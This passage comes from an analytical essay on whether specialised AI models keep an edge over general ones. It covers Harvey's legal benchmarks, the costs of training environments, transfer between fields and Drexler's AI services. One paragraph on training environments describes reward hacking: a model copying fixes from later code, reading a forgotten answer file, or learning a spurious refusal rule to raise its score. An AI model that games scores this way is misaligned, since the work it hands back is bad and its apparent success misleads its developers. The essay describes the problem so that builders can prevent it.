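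Nori and colleagues warn that exam results don't establish that a model is useful in a clinic, and say they can't rule out that GPT-4 saw some of the questions in training. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that professional exams mostly reward recalling and applying memorised information, which language models are good at. A top mark on the bar exam is weak evidence that a model can prepare a legal filing, where reasonable lawyers may disagree about strategy.

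### A legal specialist loses its lead

Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, has used both general models and one built for law. According to OpenAI, Harvey found early on that general models reasoned well but didn't know enough law. So the two companies built a custom model with the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of legal data, first from Delaware and then from the whole United States.

This seemed to work. Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024) announced a test of tasks from legal practice and reported that the company's own models clearly beat the public ones. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Launches Legal GenAI Evaluation System* (2024) reported answer scores of 74% for Harvey's system and 61% for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest general model. The gap was much wider for giving correct sources, at 68% to 24%. However, Harvey wrote the test itself, and some of its advantage may have come from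 its search tools rather than legal training, because the score for sources largely measures how well a system looks things up.

The lead lasted less than a year. In May 2025, Harvey (2025) reported that seven models, three of them from companies other than OpenAI, outscored the system it had first tested. These models ran inside Harvey's software, which the company had adjusted for them, so the scores weren't those of general models alone. But general models soon scored well on their own too. Google (2025) reported 85% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Artificial Lawyer's *GPT-5 Tops Harvey’s BigLaw Bench Eval* (2025) reported 89% for GPT-5. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that general models' scores have risen from 60% to 90% since 2024.

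Sacra's *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS*, a summary by an investment-research firm, claims that better general models forced Harvey to scrap its custom model. Harvey's own announcement says only that general models had become good enough at basic legal reasoning for the company to concentrate on carrying out tasks, using each law firm's knowledge and working with lawyers. Harvey also found that models still differed by task. Gemini 2.5 Pro was excellent at drafting but struggled with trial preparation because it had trouble with rules of evidence such as hearsay. Harvey began sending each job to the model that suited it best.

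### Harder tests, and specialists again

General models were already close to the maximum score on BigLaw Bench, so a harder test was needed to tell them apart. Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, or LAB, gives a model a folder of documents and a short request like one a law-firm partner might write. Each task has an average of 50 pass-or-fail criteria, and the model gets full credit only if it meets all of them. A model with a 97% chance of meeting each of 50 criteria, independently of the others, would get full credit on only about 22% of tasks.

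Specialised training again improved results on this test. Applied Compute, a company that trains models for businesses, gave GLM-5.1, a model with publicly available weights, further training on legal work. Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026) reports that the share of criteria the model met rose from 85.3% to 91.3%, ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at very high reasoning settings. In August 2026, Harvey presented Tenet, built from another open model, Kimi K3. According to Harvey, post-training almost doubled the share of test tasks that received full credit, a gain of 9 percentage points, and put Tenet in second place on LAB. The training used about 1,750 simulated legal tasks, data from human experts, and roughly 150 high-end chips for two months.

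All of these are vendors' claims. Harvey wrote LAB, and it trained Tenet on tasks with the same structure as the test. The software around a model, called a harness, can also distort a comparison. On a different legal test, from the data company Mercor, Kimi K3's score rose from 58.8% to 67.5% without further training when Harvey ran it in Harvey's own harness. Harvey used that harness for Tenet but listed rivals' published scores from Mercor's set-up, so part of Tenet's advantage on that test may come from the harness rather than training. A contract-negotiation test by another company, Crosby, provides better evidence. Harvey used Crosby's standard set-up, and Tenet still did substantially better than Kimi K3.

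OpenAI instead specialised mostly outside the model's weights. Its Astra for Law combines a general model with legal instructions and a large legal search index. Business Standard's *OpenAI's Astra for Law* reports that in OpenAI's own test on 200 legal research questions, the September version passed the correctness check on 54%, while GPT-6 Astra with ordinary web search passed on 38.7%. That is a large gain from better instructions and a better search index.

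The gain was much smaller on complete assignments. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence*, from November 2026, gives these results on LAB:

| System | Tasks with full credit |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 14.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra with the legal configuration | 16.2% |

The newer general model added 10 percentage points, and the legal configuration added 1.6. On a version of the test run by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, the configuration raised the score from 15.0% to 20.8%, a gain of only seven assignments out of 120.

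We can't tell from these figures whether Tenet is better than Astra for Law. Harvey says that a gain of 9 points almost doubled the number of successes, which implies that Tenet scored about 20%, but it also points out that organisations get different results because they use different harnesses and graders. The improvement from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 may also have come partly from work on law, since OpenAI has a research team working on legal AI and a general model may include a lot of training for particular fields.

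Nubank also adapted its customer service system without changing the model's weights, and it kept much of that work when it switched from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. It didn't compare this system with one using a model trained specially for bank customers, so this doesn't show that such a model would do worse.

### Proteins and weather

Specialised models have led for much longer in some sciences. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and biologists often want to predict the shape from the chain. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won the field's main blind contest in 2020 by a wide margin. It learned from protein structures that laboratories had measured over several decades.

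AlphaFold 2 is designed around the problem of protein folding. It receives a protein's chain of amino acids together with similar chains from other species. Positions in the chain that tend to change together across species are often close to each other in the folded protein. The network also passes information between every pair of amino acids by way of a third, which helps it keep distances consistent. For example, if A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C. AlphaFold 2 outputs positions in space, whereas a language model normally outputs text.

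Weather data is also poorly suited to text. GraphCast, another DeepMind model, learned from about four decades of reconstructed global weather. It divides the globe into a grid of roughly a million points and keeps 227 numbers for each, such as temperature and wind at different heights, or about 235 million numbers for a single moment. Writing them out for a language model would take hundreds of millions of tokens just for the input. GraphCast processes the numbers directly and passes information between neighbouring places on a mesh around the globe.

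Both examples are consistent with Sutton's argument, because the newer systems rely less on knowledge that scientists built in. By learning from data, GraphCast beat a leading conventional forecasting system on most measures, though that system used physical equations programmed by scientists. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, generates the positions of atoms more directly than its predecessor and drops some of the built-in geometry. But GraphCast was still trained on weather and AlphaFold 3 on molecules, and a model trained mainly on text doesn't get the same training. A general AI agent can run AlphaFold as a tool, but the specialised model still makes the prediction.

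It is harder to say how long this division will last. A developer could train one large model on text, proteins and weather. Users might then need only that model, but someone would still have had to gather the measurements and find a way to feed them to it.

### Higher ability or lower cost?

A company may train a specialised model to do a job better, or to do the same job more cheaply. The evidence that specialised models perform better is strong in fields such as protein structure, where the data are unlike ordinary text. In text-based fields, specialised training often improves a given model, but its lead over the best general models may not last. Harvey's first lead disappeared within a year, and it is too early to know whether its new one will last longer.

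Systems built for one field may keep their advantage longer on unusually large or awkward tasks. Before a merger, for example, lawyers may have to search a huge collection of documents for risks. In Harvey's test of this work, no standard system met more than 43.8% of the criteria. A harness that let one model divide the documents among several helpers brought the score to 46.1%, and further training in that harness raised it to 60.1%. This is a substantial gain in ability, if Harvey's early figures hold up.

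Lower cost can justify a specialized model even when a general model is just as good. Harvey trained a version of GLM-5.2 to fill in tables from thousands of documents. Harvey reports that its answers were slightly better and its citations clearly better than those of the strongest alternatives, at about a tenth of the cost per table cell. For searching a law firm's past work, Harvey says a small trained model came close to leading general models and cut the cost per query by 90%. According to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*, cost is a main motive for Tenet, because Harvey otherwise has to pay a rival each time it uses the rival's model.

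In text-based work, lower cost therefore seems a more lasting reason to train a specialist model than greater ability, although these 2026 savings are Harvey's own figures. A new general model can match a specialist's ability on the day it is released, but it removes the cost advantage only if it is also cheap to run.

Whether the saving justifies the training depends mainly on how much the model is used. Suppose a general model costs 20 cents per burst-pipe claim, a specialised one costs 2 cents, and training the specialised model costs 900,000 dollars. The saving would cover the cost of training after 5 million claims. An insurer with 100,000 claims a year would need 50 years to reach that number, but a software supplier that serves fifty such insurers would need only one. If the price of the general model fell to 10 cents per claim, the supplier would need more than two years to recover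 the cost, and by then it might want to start again from a better base model.

Companies may keep training models for particular fields long after general models can do the work. Some of these specialised models will exist only to save money, so we can't tell from their number whether general models can replace them.

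## How much of a leading model's skill is trained field by field?

General models overtook Harvey's first legal model within a year, but they may have had legal training of their own, since the leading laboratories pay for practice material in many kinds of office work. Much of a general model's breadth could come from hundreds of separate projects inside the laboratory. If so, people at the laboratory and its suppliers now do the domain-specific R&D that insurers and law firms would otherwise have to do themselves.

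The number of such projects a laboratory needs depends on *transfer*, which is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. If practice at coding also makes a model better at processing insurance claims, developers can skip separate projects for many occupations instead of working through them one by one.

### A training environment for claims handlers

Most of the practice material is training environments, which are simulated tasks with an automatic score. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and the companies that supply them for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute. We can work out from their account what an environment for burst-pipe claims would involve.

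An experienced adjuster would start by writing a task. She might give the model a policy, some photographs and a plumber's invoice that includes $640 for a room the water never reached, and ask it to settle the claim according to the company's manual. According to one supplier, knowledge of the field and skill at writing prompts matter more for this step than expertise in machine learning.

Engineers then build a copy of an insurer's claims software and fill it with invented customers, so the model can open files and order payments without moving real money. Suppliers already sell imitations of Excel, Airbnb and the Bloomberg terminal, which financial analysts use to look up data. One working copy can serve hundreds of tasks. A laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many suppliers use AI to hastily build buggy websites, which are useless for training.

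The task also needs a scoring rule. A program can check whether the model paid the right amount and refused the $640. The letter to the customer has no single correct wording, so a second language model might mark it against the adjuster's list of criteria. Scoring rules differ by field even in research on academic problems. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025) built Guru, a collection of problems from six fields. They compared maths answers with a known solution, ran computer code against tests, and used a small language model to judge science answers. They started with about 685,000 problems and kept 92,000, removing duplicates, problems that were too easy, and problems whose official answer was probably wrong, among others.

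Next, the builders have to stop the model from cheating, known as reward hacking. Training reinforces whatever earns a high score, even if the work is bad. On coding tasks, a model may look up the fix in a later version of the same program. A claims model might find the correct payout in a file somebody forgot to delete. It might also learn to refuse every item above $500 if the adjuster happened to put all her deliberate errors in large items. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to cheating as the most important sign of quality, and one said that preventing it takes many rounds of checking.

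In the practice runs that follow, the model attempts the same claim perhaps 64 times, and the training algorithm compares the successful attempts with the failures. If all 64 fail or all 64 succeed, the algorithm has nothing to compare and the model learns nothing. Several interviewees therefore wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3% at the start. When no attempt succeeds, a second expert may have to solve the claim without seeing the answer, to check that it can be solved. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, the developer may drop the task and move on to harder ones. Developers can also reuse the successful attempts as examples for supervised fine-tuning.

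### What laboratories pay

Barber and Denain collected these prices, some from interviews and some from published reports.

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Contract with one supplier | Often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the normal price |

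The website price comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm. It also reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of copied sites to develop ChatGPT Agent and can reuse them for later models. The other prices are based on a few people's experience in a market that changes quickly.

At these prices, a good copy of a claims system and 500 tasks at $1,000 each would together cost $800,000. In September 2025, the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That would pay for 1,250 projects of this size, though a project with 500 tasks might cover only one part of an occupation, and companies don't always spend what they have discussed.

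Computing still costs far more. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue that high computing costs are a reason to buy better tasks. They assumed that an attempt at a difficult task would soon take 500,000 tokens. At $15 per million tokens, 64 attempts cost $480, or $2,400 if the laboratory uses the task in five training runs. It would make little sense to spend that much on computing for a badly made $100 task. In August 2025 they predicted that laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. The prices that Barber and Denain heard were mostly lower. Erdil and his co-authors work at Mechanize, which builds environments and gains from high prices. They also valued computing at the retail price of xAI's Grok 4 model, which may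 be more than it costs a laboratory.

Prices are better documented than the number of experts who do the work. Companies such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing used to supply mainly human-labelled data and now also sell environments. Laboratories also have their own teams, and some work with software companies, as Anthropic does with Benchling on biology. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't very hard but managing them is. Managing them includes checking that they aren't using a language model to write the tasks.

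So people still do a great deal of work for particular fields, as the applications view predicts. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's terms, some of the R&D once done in each sector has become part of the general technology. A laboratory can spread the $800,000 over every insurer that uses its model. But we can't tell from the amount spent how much skill it produced. A model may have learned most of what it knows about claims from pretraining and need only a little practice with the software.

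### Patel's dilemma

Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that this business makes no sense if AI is close to learning as people do. He points out that people don't have to rehearse every program they might use. If models will soon learn on the job, he says, training them on Excel in advance is pointless, and if they won't, AGI isn't close. By AGI he means roughly a system that could take over 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

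One of Patel's examples comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only resembled one. The researcher said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel agrees, but he thinks the researcher missed the point, because nobody would build a training project for one laboratory's way of preparing slides and then another for the next small task. The biologist is valuable because she doesn't need a training project for each task. Similarly, a claims adjuster learns that one local plumber pads his invoices without making 64 attempts at each of 500 practice claims.

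Some people who expect rapid progress say that training environments only have to produce an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how AI can learn on the job. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have worked on for most of a century. He adds that laboratories wouldn't need to teach models to make consultants' slides if they were only trying to build a researcher.

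The other reply is that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it at every company. Patel accepts this for common tools such as web browsers. But he thinks most jobs depend on too much knowledge about a particular company for this to work, and that AI systems still have no efficient way to learn it.

Patel is right that the spending shows a weakness in today's models, but it is much poorer evidence of how long that weakness will last. Suppose a laboratory expects models to learn on the job in three years, and a claims environment that costs $800,000 would bring in $2 million of extra revenue before then. Buying it makes sense even though it will become obsolete. Patel himself expects it to take another five to ten years to build a system that learns on the job as well as people do, so there would be plenty of time to earn the money back.

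### The hope for a broad enough curriculum

Six months earlier, Mechanize's founders took a more optimistic view in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They agree that reinforcement learning on a few narrow tasks produces skills that fail outside those tasks. They compare this with language models before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when developers normally trained a model on general text and then fine-tuned it for each task. GPT-3 was trained on so much varied text that it could often do a new task after a few examples in the prompt. The founders expect reinforcement learning to produce models that can take on new tasks in a similar way once developers train them in thousands of varied environments.

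Barnett and colleagues also estimated how much practice this would take. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, trained on about 600,000 maths problems. At five minutes each, a person would need nearly six years to do them without a break. Using as much computing for reinforcement learning as leading developers use for pretraining would take about a thousand times as much as R1 used. With similar methods, this would require around 6,000 years' worth of tasks, and they give 10,000 years as the right order of magnitude.

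Adjusters can't write that many tasks by hand. The text used to train GPT-3 already existed, so OpenAI only had to collect it. Barnett and colleagues propose to use existing software in a similar way. A model receives a detailed description of a program and has to write one that behaves identically, so the original program supplies the correct answers. They admit that good tests would still take a lot of engineering, and they doubt that this method alone would automate all labour. A model that can rebuild an encryption program may still be bad at managing people. AI might also write training environments itself.

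It would also have had no practice at deciding whether a customer is telling the truth. Practice at copying software could help with claims handling only if careful work on programs carries over to other kinds of work. Patel and Barnett agree that today's training is narrow but disagree about whether more variety would fix this. Researchers have begun to measure this transfer, though so far on a much smaller scale.

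### Does maths training help with anything else?

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 openly available models that developers had trained to reason. Most of the models that were good at maths had not carried their gains over to other fields. Those trained by reinforcement learning carried over more of their gains than those trained to imitate worked solutions. But the models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also trained a single model, Qwen3-14B-Base, using only maths problems, about 47,000 of them.

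Ziheng Cheng, Huang and colleagues later repeated the reinforcement learning with nearly the same problems, using the same Qwen model and also Google's Gemma 3 12B (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, 2026). The table shows scores out of 100 before and after training, with the first experiment in the 2025 column.

| Test | Qwen (2025) | Qwen (2026) | Gemma (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH500) | 60.4 → 87.8 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
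| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Using tools (ToolUse) | Not tested | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |

The 2025 results are probably weaker evidence of transfer than they look. They include a gain of 55 points in planning, but the same untrained model already scored 54 on that test in the 2026 experiment, so much of the gain probably came from how the researchers ran or marked the test. An untrained model can lose marks by giving its answer in the wrong form, for example, and almost any training may fix that. Without the planning test, the average gain on Huan and colleagues' tests of reasoning outside maths falls from about 21 points across four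 tests to under 10 across three.

That is still transfer, and the improvement in coding appeared again in 2026. The gains were less dependable for Gemma, which got worse at science and planning but much better at using tools. Qwen got worse at using tools, so a developer who had tried only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

Training on worked solutions was riskier. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, it reduced Qwen's instruction-following score from 69 to about 42. In the later experiment, Gemma's coding score fell from 30.5 to 8.9. The worked solutions came from a larger Qwen model, and Ziheng Cheng and colleagues suspect they suited Gemma badly. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) is more cautious about reinforcement learning than Huan and colleagues, reporting that it damages other skills less than imitation does but that gains outside maths remain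 limited.

### Law, finance and other untidy subjects

Claims handling has more in common with law and finance than with competition maths. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models before and after reinforcement learning, using 16 tests of maths, code and knowledge that included law, finance and medicine. On average, the models gained 2.9 percentage points in the fields they had trained in and lost 3.2 points elsewhere. Results outside the training fields ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24.

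For a cleaner comparison, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with 1.5 billion weights: one on 40,000 maths problems, one on 40,000 coding problems, and one on 40,000 questions from other subjects. Maths training also helped with code, but the maths and coding copies both got worse on the knowledge tests.

The third copy improved at maths but did worse on the knowledge tests, the field it was meant to practise. Hu and colleagues suggest that such subjects are so varied that practice in one doesn't help with another. The training questions may also have been a poor match for the tests. Either way, the practice didn't improve results in its own field, so this experiment can't show much about how well that field's skills transfer.

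The Guru experiments trained Qwen models of two sizes, the larger with 32 billion weights, using 3,000 problems from each of six fields. The models got better at maths, code and science when they trained on other fields. They improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, predicting a program's output and answering questions about tables only when they practised that kind of problem. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues explain this by pretraining, which includes a lot of maths, code and science but much less of the other three. In their view, practice in any field can bring out abilities the model already has, but new abilities need their own practice.

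Results from a different, smaller model fit this explanation. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a Qwen model with 4 billion weights gained about 20 points on a maths test whichever field it trained on, even puzzles. Its scores on logic and puzzles hardly changed unless it trained on them. The model probably already knew the maths and learned to use it, since puzzles are unlikely to have taught it that much maths.

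This is evidence against the idea that developers can skip unusual occupations. Transfer seems to work best in fields that the internet already covers well, and an insurer's unwritten rules for spotting a padded invoice aren't online.

### Why practice can help one task and harm another

Ziheng Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results with a mathematical model in which an AI system first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning changes how often it picks each strategy. For a single training problem, a strategy's new weight on a different problem is:

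new weight = old share × (share on the training problem after training ÷ share before)^*c*

Here *c* measures how much the system's internal descriptions of the two problems overlap. Dividing each weight by the total gives the new shares.

Suppose a system can either calculate step by step or judge a case by its overall appearance. Maths training raises the share of calculation on a maths problem from 20% to 80%, a factor of 4, and cuts the share of judgement from 80% to 20%, a factor of 0.25. On a burst-pipe claim, the system used to pick each strategy half the time, and *c* is 0.5, so each strategy's weight is multiplied by the square root of its factor. The new weight of calculation is 0.5 × √4 = 1, and that of judgement is 0.5 × √0.25 = 0.25. The system now calculates 1/1.25 = 80% of the time. It will do better than before if the claim depends on adding up an invoice correctly, but worse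 if it depends on noticing that the photographs don't fit the customer's story.

The mathematics relies on simplifying assumptions, such as that training doesn't change the internal descriptions. But the researchers also compared real answers from Qwen before and after maths training, with 16 attempts at each of 240 questions. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as one would expect if training favours some strategies over others. About 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach that the original model hadn't tried on that question. Some of these approaches may be new skills, while others may be old strategies that were too rare to turn up in 16 attempts.

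On this account, training on many kinds of work should help because it would reward many strategies. Some evidence from AI agents supports this. *Corecraft* describes training in a simulated company with varied, realistic tasks and expert-written scoring criteria. It reports gains of 4.5% on an outside test of calling software tools and 7.4% on one of retail customer service. Both tests resemble office work with software, so the skills only had to transfer to similar tasks.

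None of the work described here used anywhere near the thousands of environments that Barnett and colleagues have in mind. Most of the controlled experiments used one field at a time, and the largest model in them had 32 billion weights. These experiments are evidence against the belief that a model good at maths and code will automatically be good at everything else. But they can't rule out that transfer becomes much stronger with a thousand fields, just as experiments with small collections of text could not have shown what GPT-3 would be able to do.

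### Gains across thousands of work tasks

Another approach is to look at what happens across many occupations when laboratories release better models. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech, did this with 6,648 tasks from the US government's list of what people do in their jobs. By GPT-4's estimate, a language model could save at least 10% of the time on each task. The researchers wrote about 12,000 concrete examples of these tasks and had five of 41 models answer each one. People with experience in the job gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings from 1 to 9. They rated 60% of the answers 7 or higher, which meant that a manager could use them without changes.

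The title refers to two ways AI could improve. In a *crashing wave*, models go quickly from almost always failing at a group of tasks to almost always succeeding. In a *rising tide*, they improve gradually at nearly everything. Mertens and colleagues mainly grouped tasks by how long they take a person, and found a rising tide. On their fitted curve for all models, success falls only from about 63% on one-hour tasks to 57% on ten-hour tasks. The best models' success on tasks of an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025, with similar gains on shorter and longer tasks.

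Researchers at METR, a group that tests AI models, found that success falls much more steeply with task length on software and research tasks. Mertens and colleagues calculated a slope from METR's data, which implies that a model that succeeds on 60% of tasks of a given length would succeed on about 34% of tasks ten times as long. METR summarises ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, and has applied this measure to several collections of benchmarks.

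Time horizons can exaggerate the differences between fields when the curve of success rate against task length is flat. On the curve from the MIT study, models succeed 55% of the time on tasks of about 18 hours and 50% of the time on tasks of about 100 hours. A field where models did five percentage points better could therefore have a time horizon more than five times as long. Mertens and colleagues prefer to compare success rates for a similar reason.

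Average success ranged from 50% for legal work to 69% for installation, maintenance and repair. It was 56% for computing and mathematics, although laboratories have bought more environments for those than for anything else. But the computing tasks took people about four times as long on average as the repair tasks, so comparing their success rates isn't fair. Newer models improved by similar amounts in most groups of occupations, which is more informative. If separate training projects explained most of the progress, we would expect computing to improve much more than groundskeeping, for which laboratories have presumably bought few or no environments.

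This is the best evidence here for broad improvement, but the study measured only part of what environments teach. Each model received all the information in the prompt and wrote an answer of up to 700 words. It didn't have to open a customer's file, use claims software or ask anybody a question. A model could get better at written advice in every occupation without learning to do the work itself. The study period also ended in 2025, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees expected environments for office work to take off only later. Some groups had few ratings, such as farming, fishing and forestry with 175, compared with 5,755 for computing.

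### Why scores can rise together without transfer

Models often rank similarly on different benchmarks. One that beats another at coding, for example, usually beats it at science questions too. Statisticians can summarise this with a *common factor*, a single number for each model that predicts a good part of its score on every test. A common factor does not by itself show that the number measures general intelligence, or that whatever improves one skill improves the others.

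But a common factor can appear without any transfer between fields. A laboratory might release a model every year and run separate training projects for coding, law and insurance claims. If each project improves only its own field but all the budgets grow together, the first model could score 40 in every field, the second 60 and the third 80. A single number for each model would then predict all its scores perfectly, even though training on coding did not improve the scores on insurance claims.

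To test for transfer, the laboratory would have to leave claims out of the second year's training and change nothing else. If the claims score stayed at 40 while coding and law rose to 60, there was no transfer. If it rose to 50, half of the usual gain came from practice in other fields. Published scores rarely allow this comparison, because laboratories want to sell to every industry and so have little reason to leave a valuable one out of training.

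Better pretraining is another possible cause. A larger model trained on more text may improve at coding, law and claims together. This improvement requires no separate project for each field, so it counts against the applications view, but it isn't evidence that training a model on coding makes it better at handling claims.

The cause matters most for jobs that laboratories have ignored. A common factor calculated from coding, maths and science scores predicts how a new model will do on similar tests, as long as laboratories keep training models in those fields together. It may badly overestimate how well the model will do in an occupation for which nobody has built a training environment. The insurer can't infer from a high coding score that a model will settle burst-pipe claims well, unless coding and claims scores have also risen together in models that were never trained on claims.

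## Can AI systems do the development work themselves?

If practice in one field does little to improve performance in another, each field needs its own development project. On the automated-development view, AI systems will run these projects, so an insurer could ask for a claims system and receive one.

### Services that build other services

The clearest early statement of the view that AI systems can do the development work themselves is Drexler's (2019) *Reframing Superintelligence*. It describes a future of *Comprehensive AI Services*, in which many AI systems each do a limited task, such as translating a document, and some build new systems on request.

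His argument assumes that progress in AI will gradually automate and speed up every human task. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks, so progress in AI will gradually automate and speed them up too. The conclusion follows, but the opening assumption is most of what a supporter of the applications view would dispute. The argument also gives no dates, so it is equally consistent with AI taking over a task next year or in 2060.

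Drexler adds that building a service is itself a set of tasks: interpreting the request, asking about anything unclear, suggesting a design, building and testing the system, watching how it performs, and improving it. At the insurer, a development service might ask who approves large payouts, train or prompt a model on closed claims, test it, and correct it when customers complain. A collection of services that includes this one could take on any job for which it can build a new service, so the collection would be generally capable even if no single service in it were.

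Drexler's view differs from Steven Byrnes's, in which a single design learns each job as a person does. Drexler thinks human learning is a misleading model for AI, because people learn and work with the same brain and machines don't have to. A translation program doesn't need to contain the systems that developed it. Its developer can use far more computing power to build it than to run it, and can pool experience from every copy, as a maker of self-driving cars can learn from millions of miles of driving a day. The finished product can also stay the same while people test it, which would suit an insurer, whose regulator may want to know exactly which system is settling claims.

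He expected people to remain part of the process. In 2019, programs could already search for better network designs, but people had to define what the programs searched through. He expected fundamental innovations and the definition of new tasks to depend on human insight "for some time to come". He also thought that basic AI research could run with little human guidance, while applications would need a lot of it, because somebody, such as the insurer, has to say what the product should do.

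### Would the services stay separate?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, is broadly sympathetic to the idea that AI services will replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single system that beats humans at nearly everything (*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, 2019). But he doubts that separate services could compete with a unified system for long.

One reason is that many tasks don't divide neatly between services. While writing his comments, Ngo kept in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations, essays and general knowledge and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would hold such an impression and pass it to another that wrote the essay. Dividing an insurance adjuster's work would create a similar problem. Her doubts about an invoice may come partly from the photographs and partly from the customer's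 letter. If one service checks the invoice and reports only that the prices look normal, those doubts never reach the service that approves the payment.

Drexler argues that the best way to build broad abilities is to combine focused ones. He has also replied to critics that whatever connects skills inside a single agent should be able to connect separate services too. Services could exchange rich numerical descriptions instead of short verdicts, and developers could jointly train services that often work together. He thinks most fields need few direct links to each other, since a system for organic chemistry, for example, seldom has to consult one for ancient Greek.

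Ngo's other reason is that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If hundreds of services all need to understand language and make plans, it may be more efficient to build those abilities once. It would be more efficient still if the system could pick up new tasks without retraining, but Ngo thinks such a system would no longer be a service in Drexler's sense. Critics who debated the report online similarly expected collections of specialised parts to handle each task first, and single networks trained on the whole task to replace them once there was enough data and computing power. The collections would meanwhile move on to harder tasks.

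So far, practice has been between the two. A foundation model supplies the shared abilities, and developers add separate instructions and tools for each job, as Nubank did for its support agents. Another participant in the online debate came close to predicting this by describing a language service that many other services would use and help improve.

Critics also asked what would stop someone from creating a general agent by connecting a service that makes plans to one that carries them out. Defenders answered that people could still inspect the plans. The dispute matters for safety, but it makes little difference to who does the development work, because the combined system could still build a specialised service for each job.

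A critic raised a more serious difficulty by asking how anyone would build a service to predict how disruptive a new technology will be. There are few past cases to learn from, and the next technology may not resemble them. The defender admitted having no detailed answer and relied instead on the general trend of AI doing increasingly complex tasks. This is a big concession because a development service needs material to learn from, and the systems that already do development work need a lot of it.

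### Write, run, score, repeat

Most of these systems repeatedly propose a change to a program, write the code, run it, score the result and keep what works. Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) uses this loop to write scientific software. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes how ERA works and what it produced in several fields.

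People give ERA a description of the problem, the data and a way to score solutions. A language model writes a program, and ERA runs it in isolation from other systems and records its score. The model then receives the program, its score and its output, and writes a new version. Over hundreds of rounds, this produces a family tree of programs.

ERA could always rewrite the program with the highest score, but then it might spend all its time polishing one mediocre idea. Instead it calculates a priority for every program in the tree:

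priority = rank + (1/*n*) × √*N* / (1 + *v*)

Here *n* is the number of programs so far, *v* counts a program and all its descendants, and *N* is the sum of *v* over the whole tree. A constant in front of the second term controls how much the search explores, and the team found that 1 worked well.

Suppose ERA has written 101 programs for checking plumbers' invoices, ranked from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and *N* is 900. The best program has 18 descendants, so its *v* is 19 and its priority is 1 + 0.297/20, or about 1.015. The second-best has a rank of 0.99 but only one descendant, so its priority is 0.99 + 0.297/3, or about 1.089. ERA therefore rewrites the second-best program, which it has hardly explored. If the rewrites score no better, that program's priority falls and the search can return to any earlier program. In the team's experiments, scores stopped improving after 300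 to 1,000 programs.

### What the loop achieved

One of the test fields was genomics. Laboratories can measure gene activity in individual cells, but their results also differ for non-biological reasons. Scientists have written nearly 300 tools to remove these unwanted differences. Aygün and colleagues gave ERA summaries of nine published methods, let it improve them on one dataset, and tested the new versions on a public benchmark with about 1.7 million cells. Eight of the nine beat the published originals. The best was 14% better overall than the leading published method, partly because it combined two older methods, which ERA tried on its 429th attempt.

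The team then tried other sources of ideas, including asking two other Google AI tools, Deep Research and AI co-scientist, for new ones. The table shows how many of the resulting programs beat every method on the benchmark's public leaderboard.

| Source of the idea | Programs | Beat every listed method |
|---|---|---|
| Single methods, nearly all published | 11 | 6 |
| Pairs of those methods | 55 | 29 |
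| Deep Research | 9 | 4 |
| AI co-scientist | 12 | 1 |

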